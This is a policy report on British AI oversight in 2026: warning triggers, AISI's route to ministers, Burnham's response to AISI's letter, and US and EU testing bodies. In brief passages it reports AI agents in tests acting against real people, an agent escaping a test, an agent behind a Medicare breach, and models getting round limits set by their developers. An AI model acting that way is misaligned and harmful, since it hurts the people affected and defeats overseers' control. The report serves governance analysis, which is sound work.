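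If the time horizon of the best public models, now 27 hours, doubles every four months, it will reach about 600 hours in 18 months. That is nearly four months of full-time work. So if ministers think a model that can do four months' skilled work on its own would need new law, and the law would take 18 months, they should be drafting it now.

Officials also have to count the time it takes to notice that the trigger has been reached. In the Medicare case, nearly three months passed between the breach and OpenAI's email to Australia, longer than the two months allowed for standby powers in the table.

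The formula works only for quantities that can keep doubling. A success rate cannot rise above 100%, so a model that already solves 73% of AISI's expert cyber tasks cannot double its score. For tests like these, AISI would have to base the trigger on a harder range or on the length of attack that a model can complete. The doubling time may also shorten, as it has recently, so it is safer to use the fastest plausible rate.

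#### The cost of false alarms

An early trigger will often go off when there is no real danger. Suppose that there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous, that the test detects 80% of dangerous models, and that it wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 are dangerous and the test flags 80 of them. It also flags 90 of the 900 safe models. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a flagged model is really dangerous:

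(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.08 / 0.17 ≈ 47%

More than half the alarms are false, even though the test sounds quite accurate. If ministers delayed a model's release after every alarm, companies would soon have a list of safe products that the government had held up, and ministers would start to distrust the test.

A better approach would match the response to the strength of the evidence. On the first alarm, AISI could repeat its tests and ask the developer for its private risk assessment, both of which need few resources. If a second test with the same accuracy also flags the model, the chance that it is dangerous rises to about 88%, and ministers could justify stronger action. However, both tests would flag only 64% of dangerous models. These figures also depend on the tests making independent mistakes. Two cyber ranges built by the same team may share a fault, so a laboratory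 test and a count of real incidents would make a better pair.

#### When there may be no warning

Barnett doubts that triggers can protect governments from the worst outcomes, because no reliable indicator comes before a point of no return. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or can tell what a model will be able to do until its developer has trained it. Governments may discover a threshold only after crossing it. He therefore wants them to act early to keep their options open, for instance by tracking AI chips and requiring developers to report capabilities and incidents.

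His argument is strongest where a mistake is permanent. He classes better algorithms and the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse, and the spread of untracked chips as difficult to reverse. But he thinks the political influence of AI companies and other states' refusal to accept inspections are reversible. Triggers suit problems that a government can still correct if it starts late. For problems it could not correct by then, it should take cheap precautions now. The absence of a warning sign does not justify expensive precautions, because the same argument could be made at any time against almost any technology.

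### Whether exercises improve decisions

There is little public evidence that scenarios lead the British government to make better decisions about AI. GO-Science reports that departments have used its scenarios widely and regularly ask for them, but this only shows that officials find them useful. The health department's case study describes how officials refined their scenarios by analysing interviews with clinicians, regulators and AI experts, but it does not identify a decision that changed as a result. When GO-Science (2023) updated its general guidance on futures work, one user said that the final step to action "is too often missed, or rushed".

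Experiments on scenario planning outside AI have had mixed results. Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf found that people who completed a full scenario-planning process were less swayed by how a choice was worded. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that thinking through many possible futures could make experts' forecasts worse. The experts gave each future more probability, until their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes added up to well over 100%. Officials should therefore be wary of estimating probabilities straight after a vivid scenario workshop.

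Simulated crises instead test whether people can carry out a plan under pressure. Exercise Cygnus, a three-day simulation of an influenza pandemic in October 2016, correctly found that Britain was not ready for a severe one. But by June 2020 officials had fully acted on only eight of its 22 lessons. The country had also prepared for the wrong disease, as influenza topped the national risk register from 2008 to 2020. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the preparations did not allow for people who spread Covid-19 without symptoms. Exercises can expose a bad plan, but they cannot make ministers fund a better one, and they are less useful when the real crisis differs from the simulated one.

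Exercises can at least produce measurements. Mehta suggests simulating events such as an insider's theft of a company's AI agent, then recording how long officials take to assess the report, how long the intruder stays in the system and how many organisations apply the fix. OpenAI's email to Australia took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office, which provides a real benchmark. The Cabinet Office could send a similar message to a British agency without warning and see whether the agency passed it on faster.

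The Cabinet Office could do this work. In 2026 it led an assessment of all 23 of the government's emergency response capabilities and, for the first time, had a team challenge the results. But Mengesha and colleagues found no body in charge of working out what an AI crisis would require across departments. They recommend naming a lead institution for each kind of crisis in advance, which would cost almost nothing.

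### When a trigger is reached

Although people can ignore warning triggers, AI companies have sometimes announced publicly that theirs were set off. Companies have more experience with triggers than governments because many of their safety policies rely on "if-then commitments", which require a particular safeguard if a model has a dangerous capability. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several developers announced in 2025 that new models had set off early-warning alerts, or that they could not rule out that further tests would show a model had crossed a threshold.

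The promised response is less dependable. Anthropic's early policy included commitments to pause, but Mehta notes that a rewrite in February 2026 replaced them with safety roadmaps and risk reports. Mengesha and colleagues add that Anthropic will now slow down only if its rivals take verifiable measures. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) finds that the leading developers have clear internal triggers but no shared plan for what they would do in a crisis. Anthropic's reasoning is understandable, since a company that pauses alone may hand the lead to a less careful one. A British minister would be similarly tempted to back away from a commitment if acting on a trigger threatened investment or access to American models.

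People can also avoid acting by disputing whether the trigger has been reached. METR's doubts about Anthropic's threshold for automated research show how easily such a dispute could arise. Mengesha and colleagues compare this with climate negotiations, where uncertainty about where a tipping point lies can prevent countries from acting together.

The mildest of several ways a government could bind itself is what bank supervisors call "guided discretion". They publish a standard indicator of excessive lending and can depart from it, but they must explain their decision publicly. Mehta proposes the same for an index of how fast AI capabilities are rising. Ministers could still use their judgement, but they would have to explain publicly why they ignored a warning. This would be easy to introduce, but a minister could still do nothing and give a poor explanation.

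Parliament could go further and make standby powers take effect automatically when the trigger is reached, unless MPs vote to stop them. Someone would still have to certify that the trigger had been reached, and ministers could put pressure on the AISI staff who read the indicator, because AISI answers to them. Automatic powers would also make false alarms more damaging, so they would need an expiry date and probably two independent tests.

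Triggers must also change as the technology does. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) calls thresholds imperfect but often necessary, and says that policymakers should be able to change what a threshold measures as well as its value. But a government that can revise a trigger at any time can also raise it just before a model reaches it. To keep the categories in incident reports up to date, Mehta proposes a review at least once a year, with an emergency procedure for new risks. If the same approach is used for triggers, ministers should be able to lower a threshold at once through the emergency procedure, but raise it only at the annual review.

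## How assessments reach ministers and shape regulation

A trigger is useful only if someone with the power to act learns that it has been reached. AISI's findings can reach ministers by several routes, which differ mainly in speed and in who else sees the evidence.

### From a test result to a minister

Private briefings are the fastest way for assessments to reach ministers. AISI's staff can brief the AI minister or write to the Prime Minister. Because these exchanges are private, they can cover weapons, classified intelligence and unreleased models. But if a minister ignores a private warning, Parliament may never find out.

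Publishing findings puts more pressure on ministers, and the AI Security Institute (AISI) can publish quickly. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI discovered on 28 July 2026 that agents in one of its own tests had acted against real people, and it published an account a week later.

Ministers can also publicise a finding themselves. According to the law firm Wiggin, AISI found in April 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos was "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any earlier model. That month, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), an open letter from the technology secretary and the security minister, warned business leaders that AI was learning to do hacking work that had once required rare expertise. Ministers can publish an open letter almost as soon as they have a test result, because it needs no vote or new money, but businesses do not have to act on it.

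Risk registers are slower. The AI Risk Register, which Donelan described to the Lords in 2024, was a tool for officials. The National Risk Register is the public version of a classified assessment of the emergencies the country could face. It sets out a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each one, which government departments and local emergency planners use to decide what to prepare for. The 2023 edition treated AI as a chronic risk, meaning one that does its damage gradually, and gave it no worst-case scenario. That classification suits biased hiring software better than an AI agent that breaks into a hospital's network overnight. New editions also appear only every two or three years, which is too slow to keep up with LLMs.

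Two bodies close to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, can turn findings into policy. Lord Vallance's AI Taskforce reports directly to him, and on 30 November he announced a Cabinet committee on AI that he will chair. Cabinet committees can take decisions that bind the whole government, so this one could settle a dispute between a department that wants to attract AI companies and another that wants to restrict them. The committee is meant to pursue the opportunities of AI as well as manage the dangers, so ministers will have to weigh AISI's warnings against plans for growth.

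Parliament can question ministers and publish evidence, but it often learns about problems late. In his 2025 letter about AISI's new name, Kyle promised to keep both Houses informed of its work. But when Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, questioned Burnham in September, he was relying on a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. Burnham acknowledged "risks to national security", according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

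### How officials express uncertainty

British intelligence analysts use a standard vocabulary called the Probability Yardstick, so that "unlikely" means the same thing to every reader. The National Cyber Security Centre uses it in its published assessments of AI.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | Up to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
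| Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95% or more |

Analysts state their confidence separately from the likelihood, as high, moderate or low, depending on how good the evidence is. They might call an event "likely" with low confidence, meaning that one new piece of evidence could change the estimate.

The National Risk Register uses a different scale, which runs from 1 for a chance below 0.2% to 5 for a chance above 25%. An event with a 3% chance scores 3 out of 5 on the register, but on the yardstick it is only a "remote chance". A minister who saw both ratings might think the officials disagreed. The register's scale is better for catastrophes, because a disaster that could kill thousands of people is worth preparing for even at 3%.

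Parliamentary committees don't have to use either scale. When a Lords committee called an AI catastrophe within three years "unlikely", an intelligence analyst could have read that as a 25% to 35% chance, which is surely far more than the committee meant.

### The letter of 29 November

In the summer of 2026, when Andy Burnham was about to become Prime Minister, Manthorpe found in *Andy Burnham's AI Question* that Burnham and his team did not see AI as a priority in itself. By September Burnham was promising to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain took over the G20 presidency in 2027. On Saturday 28 November he spoke to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The next day AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, sent him a four-page letter.

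They wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They called it "highly uncertain" how far this would go, and whether AI could eventually build more capable AI without human involvement, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Their main conclusion was that, if nothing changed, AI systems "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though they again said they were highly uncertain.

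According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the directors' letter also said that the methods developers use to keep models safe had "significant limitations", and that there was no reliable evidence they would be adequate for much more capable systems. The methods may still work, but aircraft can't fly without evidence that they are safe, and nobody has yet decided whether the same rule should apply to AI.

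The directors' strongest evidence came from AISI's own tests. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete alone had been doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the doubling time had fallen to under five months, and the most capable models released since then were improving faster still. Doubling every eight months multiplies task length by 2.8 in a year, while doubling every five months multiplies it by 5.3.

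The directors deserve credit for stating their uncertainty plainly, but under the yardstick they should also have said how likely the event was. "Highly uncertain" describes their confidence, and "could" is compatible with a chance of 5% or of 60%. They may have thought that any number would be spurious, which is a reasonable view of an event with no precedent. But a minister deciding how much to spend on preventing something needs to know roughly how likely it is. If the directors believed the event was a realistic possibility, "a realistic possibility by 2028, with low confidence" would have been just as cautious and much more useful.

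#### What Burnham did the next day

On Monday 30 November Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, made up of the MPs who chair the other select committees. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, asked him about AI systems advancing faster than people could make them safe. Burnham read out two passages of the letter, with the expressions of uncertainty left in, according to the transcript Byrne published that evening in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). Burnham's office published the whole letter the same afternoon.

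The caveats began to disappear almost at once. After reading out the first passage, Burnham added in his own words that the prospect of recursive self-improvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". The Straits Times, carrying a Reuters story, attributed that remark to AISI's letter. In a statement the same afternoon, Burnham said that the world "is approaching a dangerous tipping point", which is more definite than anything in the passages he had read out. Because he had published the letter, anyone could check what AISI had written, which nobody outside government could have done with a confidential briefing.

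Burnham then set out four principles for an international agreement:

- People must be able to control AI at every level, notice when it is going wrong and intervene.
- Developers must be open with governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts, possibly working inside the laboratories, must be able to check how developers manage those risks.
- AI must be a force for good, and developers must keep it out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

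Burnham wants the G20 to adopt these as a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) adds that AISI will publish proposals for international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, where Britain takes over the presidency. It also says that Burnham is offering AISI's expertise to other countries. He acknowledged that the world could not wait for the leaders' summit in November 2027.

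Burnham's own account suggests that government policy was already shifting before the scientific warning. He told the committee that he had taken considerable advice, and that his statement also drew on conversations with AI companies and other leaders. A cyber-attack, apparently AI-assisted, had hit the Department for Work and Pensions the week before. He also said that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. The letter probably gave official backing to a decision that Burnham had nearly reached. It shows that AISI's view can reach the Prime Minister and then the public within two days, but not that AISI could persuade a Prime Minister who didn't want to listen.

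The principles also do not yet bind any company. Byrne pointed out that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence, and asked whether the laboratories would accept what Burnham was proposing. Burnham replied that some people in the industry were asking governments to intervene. That is encouraging, but companies can want regulation and still resist a rule that would make them disclose what they have redacted.

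### What has changed

The clearest results so far are in the government's own computer systems. In his October statement to Parliament, Narayan reported that two pilot programmes involving 18 departments had used frontier AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 source code repositories. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that a central monitoring service had also helped to cut the time to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight.

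These are real improvements, and they rely on the same abilities that worry AISI, but the totals don't show how serious the flaws were or how many remain. The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions came about six weeks after Narayan's statement. Burnham responded by ordering a review of every department's cyber defences. His office says the Budget had already added £500 million for AI-powered defences, testing frontier AI, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, on top of £200 million from the last spending review.

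Planning for incidents involving AI agents is at an earlier stage. Narayan told Parliament that the government was taking "the first steps" towards a plan for when agents cause serious harm. Officials would need to establish quickly what had happened, contain it and help the people affected. The National Cyber Security Centre, AISI and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport are working on the plan together, so they will have to agree who is in charge when an incident occurs.

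The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is the only legislation these findings may soon change. It tightens the rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, extends them to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT, and requires serious attacks to be reported within 24 hours. Muncaster understood from Narayan's speech in October that the government would amend the bill to deal with AI-powered attacks and loss of control. In the written statement that day, Narayan said only that ministers were "considering" how to strengthen the regime.

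The amendment Burnham promised on 30 November is more modest, since it commits the government to review whether the new rules should cover its own services. Until the rules are extended to those services, a private water company could have stricter legal duties than the department that pays the state pension.

AISI's findings have had the most effect where ministers already had the power to act. Ministers can have the government's own software fixed, spend money and write to businesses without passing a law. Restricting what an AI company does usually requires a new law, and the government has made much less progress on such restrictions.

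### The bill that has not appeared

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies" developing the most powerful models (quoted in Ritchie, *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*). After Labour won the election, the King's Speech of 17 July 2024 committed the government only to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation".

The promised consultation was then delayed. In evidence published by the UK Parliament, a witness said it was rumoured to have moved into the following year. The witness also said the government had described the bill's scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's", and expected this to be too narrow to deal with systems such as ChatGPT. In a January 2026 debate recorded by Parallel Parliament (2026), a peer complained that ministers had "stalled" and that companies were preparing for heavy rules without knowing what they would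 be. There is still no bill more than 28 months after the King's Speech.

Ministers have not explicitly abandoned the idea, but they have changed the subject. Lord Leong gave the government's fullest defence in the same debate (Parallel Parliament, *AI Systems*, 2026). He argued that AI has uses in every sector, so the law should mostly regulate it at the point of use. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, asked whether this gave the developers of general-purpose models "a free pass". Leong replied that the government was still working out whether to regulate infrastructure, data, models or uses. He personally thought a single bill covering everything would be very difficult, because it might miss something.

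That is a fair objection to a general AI law, but Labour had promised a bill covering only a handful of developers. Such a bill could require OpenAI to report a security breach without settling how the law treats a bank's lending software. Confusing the two kinds of bill has made it easier to delay both.

#### The committee's call for a law

In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, called for the broader kind in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). Its inquiry began in July 2025, held ten hearings and received more than 70 written submissions. The committee found that many existing laws apply to AI but leave gaps, that no single body coordinates regulation, and that large developers can pass legal liability to the businesses that use their systems. It heard about AI that flagged workers for disciplinary action without good reason, and about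 profiling of prisoners that disproportionately affected Black and minority ethnic people.

It wants a new regulator and a dedicated AI bill, whose proposed contents Rijo (2026) describes in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*. Riskier systems would face stricter duties, and those posing a high risk to human rights would need approval before anyone could supply or use them. Companies throughout the supply chain would have to check for risks, and people would have a right to know when AI was being used in ways that significantly affected them. Parliament would put broad principles in the statute and leave the details to codes of practice, which are quicker to update.

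The committee would also ban some uses of AI, such as software that infers people's emotions, and the development of very powerful AI that risked causing widespread and very serious harm, including AI able to evade human control. AISI would presumably have to help decide which systems the second ban covered. But its directors have written that nobody has reliable evidence that today's safety methods will work on much more capable models. A strict reading of the ban could therefore cover almost any large advance, while a lenient one would let companies continue until someone proved that a model was dangerous, so Parliament would have to specify which reading it intended.

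Ministers can address most of the harms the committee describes without knowing where LLMs are heading. They can already see that an employer's software is treating workers unfairly, and they shouldn't leave those workers without a remedy while they wait for better forecasts. A new law would not be enough on its own, though. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* reports that regulators warned the committee in February that powers would achieve little without money and closer cooperation.

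Two months later the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee examined the problem in frontier AI and listed ten gaps in British safety law. They included the lack of guaranteed access to models, weak controls on models that companies use internally, no power to halt a deployment, and too few safeguards before an irreversible release. The first gap was that the government had not defined which harms and risks were acceptable. Without such a definition, AISI can report that a model completed a cyber-attack in 15 hours, but no official can say whether that result should stop the model's release.

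### Whether to learn or to legislate first

The dispute over timing is much older than LLMs. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. A government can change a new technology's course fairly easily but doesn't know what harm the technology will do. By the time the harm is obvious, people have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

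The International AI Safety Report describes a similar "evidence dilemma". If governments act on early evidence, they may adopt measures that turn out to be useless or harmful, but if they wait for proof, a sudden advance may leave them unprepared. Collingridge was mainly concerned with technologies that gradually become entrenched. The evidence dilemma also covers jumps in AI capabilities between one model and the next, which can happen before anyone depends on them.

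In February 2024 the Lords mostly favoured learning more before legislating. They thought it too early for extensive legislation aimed only at LLMs, because the technology was so new and uncertain that a law might stifle useful work. techUK's *House of Lords inquiry report on LLMs released* notes that they gave priority to accredited standards, common auditing methods and stronger powers for some regulators. The Commons science committee was a little more impatient. Its chair, Greg Clark, said in May 2024 that it was right to work through existing regulators, but that the next government should "stand ready to legislate quickly" if they lacked the necessary powers, according to Computer Weekly. In January 2026 Leong was still arguing for patience, saying that without a shared scientific understanding Britain could underreact to threats or overcorrect at the expense of innovation.

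Supporters of legislation reply that the evidence now exists. Ritchie concedes that in 2024 the case for Labour's promise relied heavily on hypothetical capabilities, but argues that models such as Mythos have since made those dangers real. Entrenchment is another danger. The technology lawyers' society SCL reported at the time that the Lords themselves feared a few companies could rapidly consolidate control of the market.

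#### What events since 2024 suggest

Learning before legislating has largely proved the right choice for deciding what a law should contain. A law written in 2024 might already have needed rewriting, because it would quite possibly have relied on a compute threshold and tests before release. Those would have missed many of Anthropic's 2026 models and the agent behind the Medicare breach.

Events favour the other side on timing. Agents have acted against real people and organisations, and the government has had to respond without the powers it once promised to seek. Voluntary access also failed AISI, as ministers could have foreseen. In May 2024 Clark's committee was already worried by reports that some developers had not let the institute test models before release. More than two years later AISI lost access for 17 days. A British law would have given ministers more than goodwill to negotiate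 with, though it might not have prevented the loss, which Muncaster attributes to the Trump administration's block on testing bodies outside the United States.

The evidence on entrenchment is mixed. Open-weight models have come closer to the frontier in cyber, so the market is less closed than the Lords feared, but Britain still depends on American companies. Leong told peers that these companies were the main providers of frontier models, and the government now uses frontier AI to protect its own systems. If a dispute over regulation led a company to withdraw its models, the government would lose some of its defences too. This is the half of Collingridge's dilemma in which a technology is hard to control because people already rely on it, and it gets worse with each department that joins the programme.

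The two sides could agree on more than they do, because some laws restrict what companies may do while others mainly produce information. People who want to learn first have little reason to oppose a duty to report incidents or to let AISI examine a model. Such duties would give the government information it might not otherwise get, and Parliament could repeal them without much harm if the risks turned out to be small. The case for waiting is stronger for bans, licences and powers to stop a release, because a mistake there could keep a useful model off the market.

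Information duties can still be badly designed. Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks told Muncaster that a reporting regime would depend on which organisations it covered and how it defined "frontier" and "incident". If the definitions are too broad, AISI's staff could spend their time reading about trivial faults. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct, and the human rights committee's plan to leave the details to codes of practice fits this advice well.

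The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is the obvious place to add a duty on AI developers to report incidents, because it is already in the House of Lords, while a separate AI bill would have to begin with a consultation. The bill's reporting duties are designed for organisations that run essential services and the IT behind them. If it passes without that duty on AI developers, the government will probably have to wait at least another year before it can require OpenAI to report an incident like the Medicare breach.

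## The United States and the European Union

The European Union can already fine developers that fail to report serious incidents, although lawyers disagree about whether its rules cover an agent that escapes from a test. The United States has no federal law of this kind, but most frontier developers are based there, and six companies signed a safety accord with President Donald Trump in September. Neither has a testing body as strong as AISI, but each can do things that Britain can't.

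### The American testing centre

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) describes a federal approach that relies heavily on executive policy and agencies' existing powers, while state laws supply many of the binding rules. A president can change executive policy by signing an order. Joe Biden's 2023 order directed federal work on AI safety, security and civil rights. Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025 and asked for a plan to remove barriers to AI development.

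The US government's AI testing body continued after Biden's order ended. His administration announced it as the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the same week Britain announced its own. It belonged to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. Trump's administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, four months after Britain dropped "Safety" from its institute's name. It has recently become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which uses Trump's preferred term for AI.

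US policy changed again in June 2026. Klare attributes this partly to evidence that advanced models were getting round the limits their programmers had set, and partly to Anthropic's disclosure that Claude Mythos was very good at finding flaws in software (*U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, 2026). Trump's order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (Executive Office of the President, 2026), lets the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, which the government helps to choose. The order rules out compulsory licensing.

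PPC Land reports that an earlier draft proposed 90 days, and that Trump delayed signing it after the industry objected. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed the final order but told reporters that the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled", according to Newsday. His criticism is mostly fair. Trump was right to change course when the models changed, but by then the government had lost almost a year and a half. In Klare's account, the evidence about Mythos also came from the company that built it, not from the government's own testers.

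#### Money and leadership

The centre is very small for a country that hosts most of the frontier developers. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. If a researcher costs $250,000 a year including overheads, that budget would pay for 40 researchers and leave nothing for computing. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

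CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. The administration hired one in April 2026 and fired him within days. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that his replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head. The centre still had no permanent director in November. AISI has also lost senior people, but some of its leaders have been there since 2023.

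The $10 million figure understates what the American government spends on understanding AI, because the NSA and other security agencies have their own staff and secret budgets. But outsiders cannot tell how much of that money goes on testing frontier models.

#### Two routes to the models

The centre gets models through voluntary agreements much like AISI's. It announced the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, and has since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. On 5 May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* explains that the centre can test models before and after release, and that developers may supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed.

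The June order created a second route, in which the Commerce Department, the centre's parent, is only consulted. The Treasury, the NSA and the Department of Homeland Security's cyber agency designed the voluntary framework. The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the framework, but did not disclose the document, the measures it would use or the start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). CBS News reported on 10 September that the framework was still secret (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

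In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of advocacy organisations argued that Congress could not write good rules for frontier AI without seeing the framework. Some secrecy is reasonable, since publishing a cyber test would help developers train for it and attackers learn from it, but this does not explain why the administration also withheld the start date.

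The framework had still not appeared by mid-October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls it a "de facto" licensing system, although the order bans licensing. It may well work like one. Companies that want federal contracts have reason to volunteer, and they have seen that a dispute with the government can shut a company out. In February, in a dispute unrelated to testing, the Defense Department declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" because the company would not let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The designation essentially barred Anthropic from federal contracts.

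Conner also asks whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. This is the most important American question for Britain, because AISI lost early access to American models for 17 days in September. The June order does not mention allied governments, so it is unclear whether AISI could be a "trusted partner" or would get access only after the partners Washington had helped to choose.

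#### Tests, secret and public

The centre published some of its evaluations until this summer, and in August members of Congress began asking why it had stopped. Prabhakar and colleagues cite the centre as one of their sources for the finding that, by mid-2026, leading Chinese models were three to eight months behind the best closed American ones. This is close to AISI's estimate of four to seven months for open-weight models in cyber, although the two estimates rest on different comparisons.

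The centre also uses outside companies. In October Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, published DualChem, a set of chemistry tasks that government agencies can use to judge a model's risks. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes it as the first product of Scale's partnership with the centre. The centre has $10 million, so it needs this kind of help. But Meta, one of the developers whose models the centre might test, bought almost half of Scale in 2025, so the centre should do its own check of the benchmark before relying on it.

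Most of the responsibility for cyber testing has moved to the intelligence agencies. The June order requires a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities, and the NSA's director uses it to set the threshold for a covered model. The NSA employs some of the world's best hackers and knows which targets matter, so it can probably design more realistic tests than a standards institute. But its results will be of little use to Congress, independent researchers or most companies, because it can't publish them.

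The Department of Energy, whose laboratories design American nuclear weapons, has no named role in the order. The department helped Anthropic build a filter for dangerous nuclear questions in 2025, and only its scientists can safely judge whether an answer about weapon design is correct. The order is about cyber-attacks, so it can work without the department, but a general system for testing frontier models would need the department's expertise.

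The centre's independence is now in doubt. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that officials could change or suppress findings to please the technology industry, while others expect the centre to gain influence and perhaps money. Britain moved AISI into the Cabinet Office this year and faces the same trade-off between independence and influence, though AISI, unlike the centre, still publishes.

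#### Looking ahead

American foresight work on AI is mostly military. The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* requires the Pentagon to set up a committee that meets at least every three months. Its tasks include working out how people could override AI systems, what staff, money and infrastructure the department will need, and how adversaries might use artificial general intelligence. A report is due by 31 January 2027. Trump has separately asked his science advisers for a report on AI's risks.

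The committee has a much narrower remit than GO-Science's scenarios, but Congress set the committee's deadline in law. GO-Science had no statutory deadline and published its first full set of scenarios 15 months late.

#### The accord and its deadlines

The most visible result of this year's change of mind is the accord of 29 September. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. They had no dates until early December, when the companies met the president's new Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX each agreed to do:

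| Step | Due by |
|---|---|
| Set up a team of its own to watch over model safety | End of December 2026 |
| Appoint an outside auditor | End of December 2026 |
| Publish a dated plan for technical safeguards | End of December 2026 |
| Adopt basic in-house standards for the safeguards | End of January 2027 |
| Try to have independent board members meet and check compliance | End of January 2027 |

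The dates make the accord much easier to check. On New Year's Day a journalist can ask each company to name its auditor, whereas nobody could have checked the undated promises of September. The commitments are still weak, because the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work and a company could hire one on 31 December and show it very little. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with the centre, is not among the six. In November the administration had still not said how it would monitor compliance with what Trump called "tremendous self-policing".

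### The European AI Office

The European Union passed its AI Act before it had many people who could test models. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its rules for general-purpose models, which include LLMs, have applied since August 2025. The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce those rules since 2 August 2026.

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks, test the model, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used fewer than 10^26 operations, so the Act probably covers more of them than it would with a 10^26 threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold based on its capabilities or number of users, so the rule can still cover capable models as better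 algorithms reduce the compute needed to train them.

The AI Office and the Commission have powers over developers that British law does not give AISI. The AI Office can demand documents from a developer. If these are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access through the developer's interface or even to the source code. The Commission can then require the developer to reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

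#### Staff and technical skill

When the Commission set up the AI Office in 2024, it planned to employ more than 140 people. That is similar to AISI's headcount, but the AI Office's staff were to include lawyers, economists and policy specialists, and only one of its five units dealt mainly with AI safety. The others did work such as promoting research and encouraging businesses to use AI.

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that overseeing agents requires deep technical expertise and expensive institutions, which governments are struggling to provide. The AI Office has particular difficulty hiring experts because Commission jobs normally go to EU citizens, which rules out most American researchers and, since Brexit, most British ones. It also has to compete with companies' salaries, as AISI does, but unlike AISI it can't point to two years of results or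 offer recruits priority access to unreleased models.

In 2025 the office tried to buy some of the expertise by inviting bids for contracts, worth about €9 million, to help test models for risks such as weapons, cyber-attacks and loss of control. Hiring contractors is sensible for routine testing, but officials who cannot design a test themselves will find it hard to judge a contractor's work.

#### What developers have to hand over

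European law gives regulators better access to documents than to unreleased models. The Act mainly applies to models that a developer puts on the market, so it creates no general right to test them beforehand. AISI can often test models before release, but only if the developer agrees.

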